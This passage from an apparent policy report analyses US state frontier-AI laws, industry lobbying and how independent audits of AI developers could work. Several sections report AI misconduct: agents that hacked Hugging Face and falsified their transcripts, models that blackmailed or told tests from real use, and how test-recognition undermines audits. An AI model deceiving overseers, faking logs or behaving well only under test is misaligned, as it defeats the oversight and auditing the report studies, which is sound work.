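Chamber of Progress, which lists Google, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among its partners, raised a better objection to the audit. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, told WIRED that Illinois would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors" under a regime that was "all liability and no standards". The NYU Stern Center replied that companies and auditors had until 2028 to prepare, and that the law would encourage people to develop the missing standards. That is plausible, but the first auditors will still have little precedent to work from.

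Fear of a patchwork, in which companies face different rules in every state, has influenced the laws more than any of these arguments. Legislators responded by copying each other's definitions and duties. This gave companies a reason to accept a third law but made any addition, such as the Illinois audit, look like a breach of the deal. Kudon told the committee that the audit violated the principle of three states following one framework.

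Industry has also put money into elections. Leading the Future is a political committee whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. When Bores ran for Congress, the committee bought advertisements claiming that the RAISE Act would "crush jobs", Axios reported. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Meta had also started a political committee to resist regulation. Even after their bill passes, legislators may therefore face an expensive campaign against them at the next election, and other legislators will notice this.

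### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed position

In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic got several changes to the bill and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but didn't fully endorse it.

Anthropic went further the next year and supported SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. Nathan Calvin of Encode said this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the main requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company hadn't opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonizing it with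 other standards. OpenAI does not appear on the committee's list of opponents. Still, its proposal would have let it substitute a federal agreement or the EU code for much of the law, which the final text does not allow.

The two companies clashed again in Illinois in April 2026. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have shielded a developer from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did over $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer had caused it intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which combined safety frameworks and incident reports with protections for children. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on AI liability bills in New York and Rhode Island, called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible" in an interview for *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest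 battleground* (Munis, 2026).

About a month later, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, including its audit provision. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said that OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield. This is hard to believe in full, because the shield was the best-known part of the bill and an OpenAI spokesperson had defended the bill's approach in April.

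Lehane (2026) explains the reasoning behind OpenAI's new position in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. If Congress doesn't act, states that copy each other can create something close to a national standard, a process he calls "reverse federalism". He lists audits as one of its core elements and warns states against adding much else. A nearly identical law in another state adds little cost for a company that already has to comply with SB 53, and the company may accept the audit in exchange for uniformity. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

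Anthropic has proposed a federal law that could weaken the states' role. In June 2026, it wrote that states should keep "full authority to legislate" unless Congress passed a strong law. In October, a draft bill it had circulated in Congress became public. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would require independent evaluations and let a court block dangerous models, but would also override certain state laws, including California's.

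Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended narrow preemption in return for stronger national rules. He promised to clarify that states would keep an important role, such as setting standards for evaluators. The blogger thezvi quoted this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replied that the draft fell far short of the "very strong federal standard" Anthropic had always said preemption would require. On this evidence, civil-society groups have reason to treat both companies as allies on particular bills and to read each new draft closely.

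### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while legislators were still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, Johnston and the Midas Project. It sent the subpoenas as part of Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its original nonprofit structure.

OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors were behind its critics. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, it asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and for communications between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed. OpenAI also asked for his private communications about SB 53. Johnston said OpenAI wanted, in effect, a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

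Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 before saying so publicly, because he didn't want the dispute to distract from the bill.

Kwon replied that Encode had backed Musk in the case without fully disclosing its funding, which raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". He said subpoenas were a normal way to gather information and it was standard for a sheriff's deputy to deliver them. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so it was reasonable to ask whether Musk paid for its work.

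It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill to answer that question. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and urged the company not to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Outsiders can't establish what OpenAI intended, but a demand like this, whatever its purpose, is a serious burden for a group with one or three employees. Encode refused to hand over any documents and had heard nothing more by October 2025.

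### Who pays for the groups, and other objections

Kwon's question about money is a fair one to ask of any group that writes laws. The Future of Life Institute has disclosed that its largest gift, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is another major funder of the field. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded research at Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, both of which supported SB 53.

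The same few donors pay for research into AI's dangers and for campaigns based on that research. Critics see this as a closed circle, but the same overlap would appear if people who worry about AI funded everyone working on it. A better test is whether the groups' claims depend on research their donors paid for. Wisor's testimony about biological weapons relied on the companies' own evaluations, and OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

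The groups are also close to some of the companies they want to regulate. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic helped with the text of SB 53, asked for changes to SB 315 alongside the Secure AI Project, and sent representatives to the Illinois signing. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group co-founded by Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Someone could reasonably suspect that these laws suit Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and would like its rivals to have to do the same. Anthropic made a similar argument when it told legislators that SB 53 would create "a level playing field".

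The groups can point out that they keep asking for more than Anthropic offers. The letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation published says AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", with no exception for Anthropic. A law can also serve both the public and one company. But a group that depends on a company's money, or on its support to pass bills, may hesitate to push for rules the company dislikes, and outsiders would find that very hard to detect.

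Another criticism is that the groups focus on rare catastrophes while biased hiring software and chatbots are already harming people. The frontier laws do ignore such harms, but state legislators as a whole still consider them. MultiState, which follows state legislation, was tracking 1,054 AI bills in 2025, and its *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the number of bills about catastrophic risk at only a handful each session. Groups that work on children's safety and consumer protection also signed the letter to the Senate. The criticism applies more to donors, who could have funded other work, than to legislators.

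### After a law passes

Once the governor signs a bill, agencies work out the details, so civil-society groups have to send them comments instead of lobbying legislators for votes. California's Department of Technology must consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies before it recommends changes to SB 53's definitions. The committee's summary doesn't mention advocacy groups, so they may have to ask to take part. New York's rule-making gives them another opportunity to take part.

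Newsom's executive order of September 2026 could matter more than either. According to Moses, it directed state agencies to produce recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies and wider incident reporting. The agencies had not published them when Moses wrote, around the deadline.

Groups can also file complaints, as the Midas Project in effect did when it publicly accused OpenAI. They can report incidents to Cal OES or sue under older laws, as four nonprofits did in November.

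Civil-society groups also work on new bills. In 2026, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced a bill that would have required safety and child-protection plans. The White House opposed it, and it didn't become law. In California, State Senator Josh Becker plans a Frontier AI Safety Act that would make major developers devote a set share of their research to safety, publish the figures and have them independently verified, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). Companies might relabel ordinary research as safety work, so the bill's effect would depend on how it defines safety research.

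These proposals will test the alliance behind the Illinois law. Wisor wants outside experts to judge whether a model is ready for release, which goes well beyond checking whether a company keeps its own promises. Lehane warns against such additions and says highly technical reviews belong with the federal government. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that today's modest standards could either lead to stronger ones or "get locked in as the long-term norm". If the companies' support depends on uniformity, lock-in looks more likely, at least until another serious incident.

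Officials also need to understand the technology, and for now they learn much of it from people with a stake in the outcome. Becker held a two-day forum with AI experts in October 2026 to ask what safety research existed and what was missing. Committee hearings give legislators less time and leave more room for error. Wisor told Illinois senators that model capabilities double every four months. Researchers have found that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles at roughly that rate, which is a narrower claim. A legislator without technical staff would have had no easy way to know the difference.

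## What would an independent audit check, and how much access would it need?

An auditor working under the Illinois law will mostly check whether a company kept the promises in its own framework and published what the law requires. That work depends more on internal records and interviews than on examining the inner workings of a model. Detecting whether a model lies, or whether a company misreports a model's answers, requires deeper access. There is not yet a way to verify some claims about what a model would never do.

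### What the Illinois auditor has to decide

The auditor Illinois requires examines a company's compliance and might never run a model. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits "of AI models", which is a slightly inaccurate description of what is audited.

The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10. That section requires a company to publish and follow a framework, explain changes to it, publish a report with each release, send the state summaries of risk from internal use, and avoid false statements. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reports critical safety incidents, because that duty is in section 15. But the framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents, and the auditor has to check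 whether staff followed that description, so an audit could still cover incidents indirectly.

The auditor mainly has to conclude whether the company has "substantially complied", so a company can pass despite some failures. The report must describe any material deviation, give the reasons for it, and recommend better ways of ensuring compliance. It must also include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The auditor must explain the methods and information behind the findings, and the lead auditor signs the report.

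The company must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. It can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict notes and copies. The act doesn't mention interviews or a right to run the model. An auditor could argue that "materials" include the model itself, but a company could reply that the word means only documents.

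Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company makes the redactions, on the same grounds that apply to its other published documents. Neither office has an express right to the full report, and the company can still redact it if either asks to see it. But the act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation. The company must keep a full copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

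The duty to hire an auditor begins on 1 January 2028 at the earliest, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company that hired its auditor late in 2028 could argue that it had complied, and the public might not see a report until 2029. The first audits may also have little to examine, because the Illinois framework duty begins the same day as the audit duty.

The attorney general can sue a company that skips the audit or violates its framework. An audit report that finds deviations carries no penalty itself, but it would help the attorney general prove that the company violated the framework.

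### Compliance, truth and adequacy

Auditors can check whether a company follows its framework, whether its claims about a model are true, and whether the framework is good enough. A company can pass the first two checks and fail the third. Suppose a company promises to test every model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It runs the test and truthfully reports that the model gave no useful help. But the test consists of ten easy questions that a dangerous model could also fail, so the public still knows almost nothing about the danger.

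The Illinois audit clearly covers whether the company kept its promise, but only partly covers whether the company's claims are true. The auditor has to consider the ban on false statements because it is in section 10. But the ban has a good-faith exception, so an auditor who saw that a claim rested on a careful internal test could find the company compliant without repeating the test or learning whether its result was right.

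The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate. The recommendations in the auditor's report concern compliance, so an auditor who thought the ten-question test was useless would have no duty to tell the public. The assessment of internal controls comes closest to a judgment about quality, but a developer can have excellent controls for following a framework that requires little of it.

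*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit, in which the auditor would verify the company's claims and also compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they would benefit from a bigger market for audits, but most of what they propose resembles what auditors already do in other industries.

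### An audit of one promise

A common kind of promise is "We will not release a new model until dangerous-capability tests are complete." An auditor first has to settle what "release" and "complete" mean. "Release" could mean the public launch or the day the first outside customer gets access. "Complete" could mean the last test has finished running or someone has reviewed the results. If the company's framework doesn't define these terms, the auditor should state which reading the finding depends on. The auditor also needs the version of the framework that applied on the release date, because the company may have changed it since.

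The auditor asks for the test plan, the results, the release checklist and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. In this example, the plan lists 12 tests, the last result is dated 10 March, managers approved the release on 12 March, and the public launch was on 14 March. An auditor who saw only these documents would conclude that the company kept its promise.

The auditor then separately interviews an engineer who ran the tests, a manager who approved the launch and a salesperson. The salesperson mentions that 30 business customers had early access. This was missing from the documents because the checklist covered only the public launch.

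**Logs.** Server records show that the first of these customers used the model on 6 March, four days before the tests ended. The auditor also compares digital fingerprints of the model files, which are short codes computed from each file that change if anyone alters it. If the version customers used and the version the company tested had different fingerprints, the company might have trained the model further after the tests.

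**Repeated tests.** The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests to check that the company tested the model as it described. Suppose the company reported that the model solved 12% of a large set of hacking tasks, and the auditor reruns 50 of them chosen at random. If the company's figure is right, the model should solve about six, and would solve between two and ten about 95% of the time. Eight successes would be consistent with the company's report, but twenty would suggest that the company ran the test badly or differently from how it described.

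**Finding.** The company kept its promise for the public launch but broke it for the early customers, if "release" includes them. If the deviation was material, the auditor would describe it in an Illinois report, along with the company's explanation. The company might say that the early customers were evaluating the model. Under the act, giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, though the company's own promise may be broader. The auditor would need the contracts with those customers, or their usage records, to decide whether this was true.

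This audit required dates, fingerprints, permission to run the tests, and an employee willing to tell the auditor about the early customers. It did not require access to the model's weights.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be actively trying to deceive them.

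The levels use three terms for access to a model. With *black-box* access, an auditor sends queries and reads the answers. *White-box* access lets the auditor inspect everything inside the model, including its weights and intermediate calculations, and *grey-box* access lets the auditor inspect only some of it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
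| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across several teams | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
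| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that involves tampered monitoring, hardware or several colluding parties |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections of facilities; several independent audit teams | Completely new ways to evade checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only Level 1 was achievable. They expected Level 2 to become possible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it, and Levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest. They recommended Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. By their very uncertain estimates, a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year. A Level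 2 audit could cost as much as Illinois's maximum fine for a company's first failure to have an audit.

The example about early customers is roughly a Level 2 audit. One sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for that level is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which covers only one release. If a company made 20 releases in a year and broke its promise for two of them, an auditor who checked five at random would miss both with a probability of 15/20 × 14/19, or about 55%.

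The Illinois act doesn't specify a level, so an auditor who read documents and mostly took managers at their word, which is close to Level 1, might still meet its requirements. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist so far for auditing frontier AI.

Even a careful auditor can draw a correct conclusion about one part of a company and wrongly apply it to the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an *abstraction error*. For example, a company may have a well-protected public model and a much riskier one that only its staff use. It may also change a filter or give a model a new tool a week after the audit, without changing the model itself.

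The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the first problem. An unreleased model powered most of the agents, so the public could have learned nothing about the attack from even a flawless audit of OpenAI's release decisions. An Illinois auditor will have some reason to look beyond release decisions, because frameworks must cover the risks of internal use.

### Does more access make a better audit?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much access improves an audit compared with two other resources. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job on three tasks, and varied what each probe had to work with:

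- **Access** began with the model's answer, followed by the numerical scores behind the answer and then the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output. The probes got the layer nearest the output first.
- **Data** was the number of queries or replies that the probe could study.
- **Compute** was the size of the probe, measured in parameters.

The researchers ran every combination 64 times, changing the random choices involved in the experiment.

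The fairness task used 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes. Each probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the classifier's predictions, so an auditor who collects enough of them already has the necessary information.

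Access mattered much more for detecting manipulation. Here the researchers trained 1,500 classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer that sometimes reported a classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. They measured how well the probe separated honest from manipulated responses on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. (This measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one.)

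When the probe saw only the final answers, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the numerical score behind each answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. A developer can easily change a yes to a no, but faking a whole set of calculations that fit the auditor's question would be harder.

The lie-detection task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen). In some conversations, the model's instructions told it to deceive the user. Probes without access to hidden layers scored 0.90 on average after training on 3,000 conversations. With access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 after training on 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so an auditor looking for this kind of lie would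 gain little from seeing the whole model.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra data or access sometimes lowered scores on these lies. This is likely because the probes had learned features specific to one kind of lie, such as traces of the instruction to deceive. A real auditor wouldn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

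The small classifiers are a limited guide to frontier models, since each takes five numbers as input and has fewer than 1,000 parameters. The logic behind the results probably still applies, because at any scale an auditor needs many answers to measure an average and can't tell from a bare yes or no which question was answered. But the specific quantities almost certainly don't apply. In the manipulation task, more than about 100 queries per classifier added little, but that figure shouldn't be used for a system that handles any request in any language. The four language models are more realistic, although the researchers tested them on only one kind of audit, with benchmark data. Goyal and colleagues say it remains open how large models would behave across a wider range of audits.

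The experiment is useful for deciding what access an auditor needs to test claims about a model. If a company refuses to open a model's hidden layers, it could offer many more queries instead, which would be a reasonable substitute in a fairness audit but a poor one in an audit meant to catch manipulation. The experiment is less useful for checking a promise about releases, because it did not cover documents, server logs or interviews, which an auditor would need most for that.

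### Three researchers, six days

Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what OpenAI, under pressure, was willing to let researchers examine. It was a study of one incident rather than an audit of the company's compliance, but the researchers faced many of the problems an auditor would.

On 29 July 2026, the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question and also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the start as 7 July, which is when nearly all the evidence begins.) The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards,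 the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack.

Within those limits, OpenAI gave fairly generous access. Three researchers read unredacted transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI gave them more data when they asked. They also couldn't run experiments on the main model behind the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

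Staying longer gave the researchers a more complete set of transcripts. The original plan was a two-day visit, for which OpenAI supplied transcripts it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. It then invited the researchers back twice, for six days in total. On the last visit it gave them a much larger set, 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board. To test whether this set was complete, the researchers took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

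The researchers also needed a lot of computing power. OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR took no other payment. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the researchers could check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

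OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed part of an agent's name to protect its intellectual property. In return, the researchers could describe the terms of the work, and they opened the report with a statement about redactions. According to that statement, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admitted that worrying about discouraging future invitations affected some of their drafting decisions.

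People disagreed about how independent the investigation was. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a third-party assessment and says that CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have full control over what they publish and the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes.

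The commenter is right about the terms, but the findings suggest that the researchers could still do serious work. They published evidence that agents had falsified transcripts, which was unfavorable to OpenAI. The narrow scope did more damage than the redactions, because the researchers had agreed to leave out questions about OpenAI's safeguards and its response to warnings, which were probably the most useful ones for a regulator.

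An Illinois auditor should be in a stronger position. The law sets the subject of the audit, and the company can redact the published report only on certain grounds, such as trade secrets or security. It can't remove information just because it isn't already public. But the company can impose similar conditions on how the auditor reads sensitive material, and the auditor may have to argue with the company over which materials are "reasonably necessary".

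### What clean test results can't rule out

Suppose an auditor has every record and runs a model 3,000 times without seeing it do anything dangerous. If the model fails in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent runs is (1 − *p*)^3,000. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

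The auditor can get the same answer quickly by dividing three by the number of clean runs. After 300 clean runs, the auditor could claim only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Claiming less than one failure in a million would take about 3 million clean runs. Even a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day if users sent the model 10 million similar requests daily.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Attackers choose their requests deliberately and keep trying until one works, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor who sends 3,000 ordinary requests learns very little about whether such an attack would succeed.

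A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in them. Then just 300 of the 3,000 runs provide evidence about ordinary use, so the auditor can claim only that the failure rate there is below about 1%. If the model recognises every test, the auditor can't claim any limit on that rate. In practice, the auditor won't know what share of the tests the model recognised.

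*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no number of clean tests can prove that a model has no dangerous goal, because a model that hides such a goal during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. The paper cites experiments in which models from several leading companies engaged in blackmail and distinguished tests from real deployment. An auditor also can't assume that a model's logs are accurate, because some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of their transcripts.

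Tests are much better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. If a model writes a working cyberattack once, the auditor knows it can. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for showing what a model can do and for measuring bias, but they object to using them as proof that a model has no hidden objectives or never deceives people.

They also rate SB 53 as presuming a level of access that independent verifiers don't have. This seems too strong a reading of the law, which requires companies to summarise their risk assessments but not to prove that a model has no hidden goals. It is still a fair warning about how people might read those summaries. An auditor can verify the statement "we saw no deception in 3,000 runs" but not "the model doesn't deceive", and a careful auditor would object if a company published the second claim based on the first.

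Seth and Sankarapu also want auditors to look inside models, though they concede that current methods aren't mature enough to be conclusive. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 950 of the 1,000 lies in a million responses, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest responses. An auditor would therefore have to check about 11 flagged responses for each lie found. Results from Goyal and colleagues suggest that a probe could do much worse on kinds of lies it wasn't trained to detect.

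Access to a model's internals can still help a human auditor. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which one team could examine a model's weights and training data, while another could only send it queries. Only the first team discovered the model's hidden objective.

### Why companies resist opening their models

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A model's weights and training methods are worth a lot of money, and a rival or foreign government that stole the weights could run the model without any of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen. Each additional person with access gives thieves someone else to bribe, hack or impersonate.

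Even query access has risks. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use it to work out how a model is built, extract some of its training data, or train a cheaper model to imitate it. Logs may contain users' private conversations. An audit report that described an unfixed weakness in detail would also help attackers.

These arguments mostly support controlling how auditors see information, and are much weaker as reasons to withhold it altogether. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict agreements. OpenAI let three outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts on its own premises during a crisis. The Illinois act allows the same kind of precautions.

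The precautions can also weaken an audit. An auditor who may not take notes or keep copies will find it hard to defend a disputed finding months later, or to explain it to the attorney general. The act exempts auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them, but a company could use its security rules to ensure that few exist. It would be better for the company to store the auditor's notes on its premises, in a form it couldn't alter.

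Giving auditors only the access needed to check each claim would avoid much of the conflict. To check when a company released a model, an auditor needs dates and file fingerprints, so the company can keep the weights private. Testing a model for deception requires at least some of its internal calculations, but the company could run the auditor's probe on its own computers and share only the scores. The auditor would then have to trust the company to use the right model and report the scores honestly, unless secure hardware or cryptographic proof could confirm both.

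## Who may act as auditor, and who pays?

Illinois lets a developer choose and pay its own auditor, within limits. California has created an official status for expert auditors and a register with rules of conduct, but it doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Neither state has an official who assigns auditors to companies, and few organizations could do the audits well.

### What the states ask of an auditor

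The table compares the Illinois audit clause with two laws that California's governor signed on 9 September 2026. The Illinois details come from the 19 May version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), and the California details come from the final texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the enacted Illinois rules in similar terms.

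| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A duty on large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year | A voluntary status, IVO, for expert auditors | A compulsory register for anyone who sells a "covered AI audit" |
| Who judges the auditor | At first, the developer | The state's Government Operations Agency | The same agency keeps the register but doesn't test applicants |
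| Expertise | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety | Ability to assess AI risks, and enough technical staff | The audit team must together have the necessary knowledge and skills |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No dependence on the company's management or operations | No interest likely to impair objectivity, and no auditing of one's own work |
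| Payment by the company | Allowed, if it doesn't depend on the result | Allowed at market rates, if it doesn't depend on the result | Allowed, if reasonable |
| Methods | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices | The applicant proposes its methods and the agency considers them | Widely recognized industry standards, where suitable ones exist |
| Date | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

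Under the Illinois wording, an accounting firm that employs no AI specialists could qualify if it had experience hiring them under contract. The clause doesn't define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would surely count, but a large consulting contract might not. The auditor's report must name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest, so readers could at least learn of some conflicts afterward.

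SB 813 requires the agency to publish its criteria by January 2028, not May 2027, the date given in Moses's overview. To write them, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It also needs procedures for suspending or removing an IVO over problems such as misrepresentation, poor records or a lapse in cybersecurity. Illinois developers will have to start hiring auditors on the day California's criteria are due, so they probably can't rely on a list of California-approved auditors for their first audit.

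AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly analysis, covered only audits required by state statute. The change matters for frontier AI because no California statute requires frontier developers to be audited. Under the final wording, a developer that voluntarily hires someone to check its compliance with SB 53 will probably need a registered auditor.

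To register, an auditor only has to submit its contact details, any certifications it has, a description of up to 500 words, and a document explaining which standards it applies and why its methods should be considered accurate. The conduct rules are stricter. An audit report must disclose what the auditor couldn't assess and any material gaps in access, which the Illinois clause doesn't expressly require. An auditor also can't assign anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.

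Legislators weakened the rule on auditors going to work for the companies they audit. An earlier version of the act barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final act bars them from seeking one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends. Licensed accountants are exempt from the act's independence rules if they follow those of their profession, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This exemption may bring large accounting firms into the market, although their professional rules weren't written for audits of AI laboratories.

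The agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer it to the attorney general, but must first give it a chance to correct or contest the violation. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Registration fees can't exceed the cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and had to split a $5 million cost equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which would keep out small specialist groups. The Legislature could avoid this by paying part of the cost.

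Connecticut and Virginia have gone less far. Connecticut passed HB 5222 in May 2026, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The law set up a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five expert-led IVOs to assess AI systems against state standards. Companies take part voluntarily. Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April, asks the state's Technology and Science Commission to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful. An Ohio bill, which had not passed by October, would let the attorney general revoke an IVO's license if its methods became obsolete. The other states could usefully copy this condition, since a test of a 2026 model may be of very little use in auditing a 2028 one.

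SB 813 gives developers no strong reason to use the auditors approved under it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step toward audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right, California has arranged a supply of auditors before creating any demand for them, while Illinois did the reverse.

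### The legal protection that California dropped

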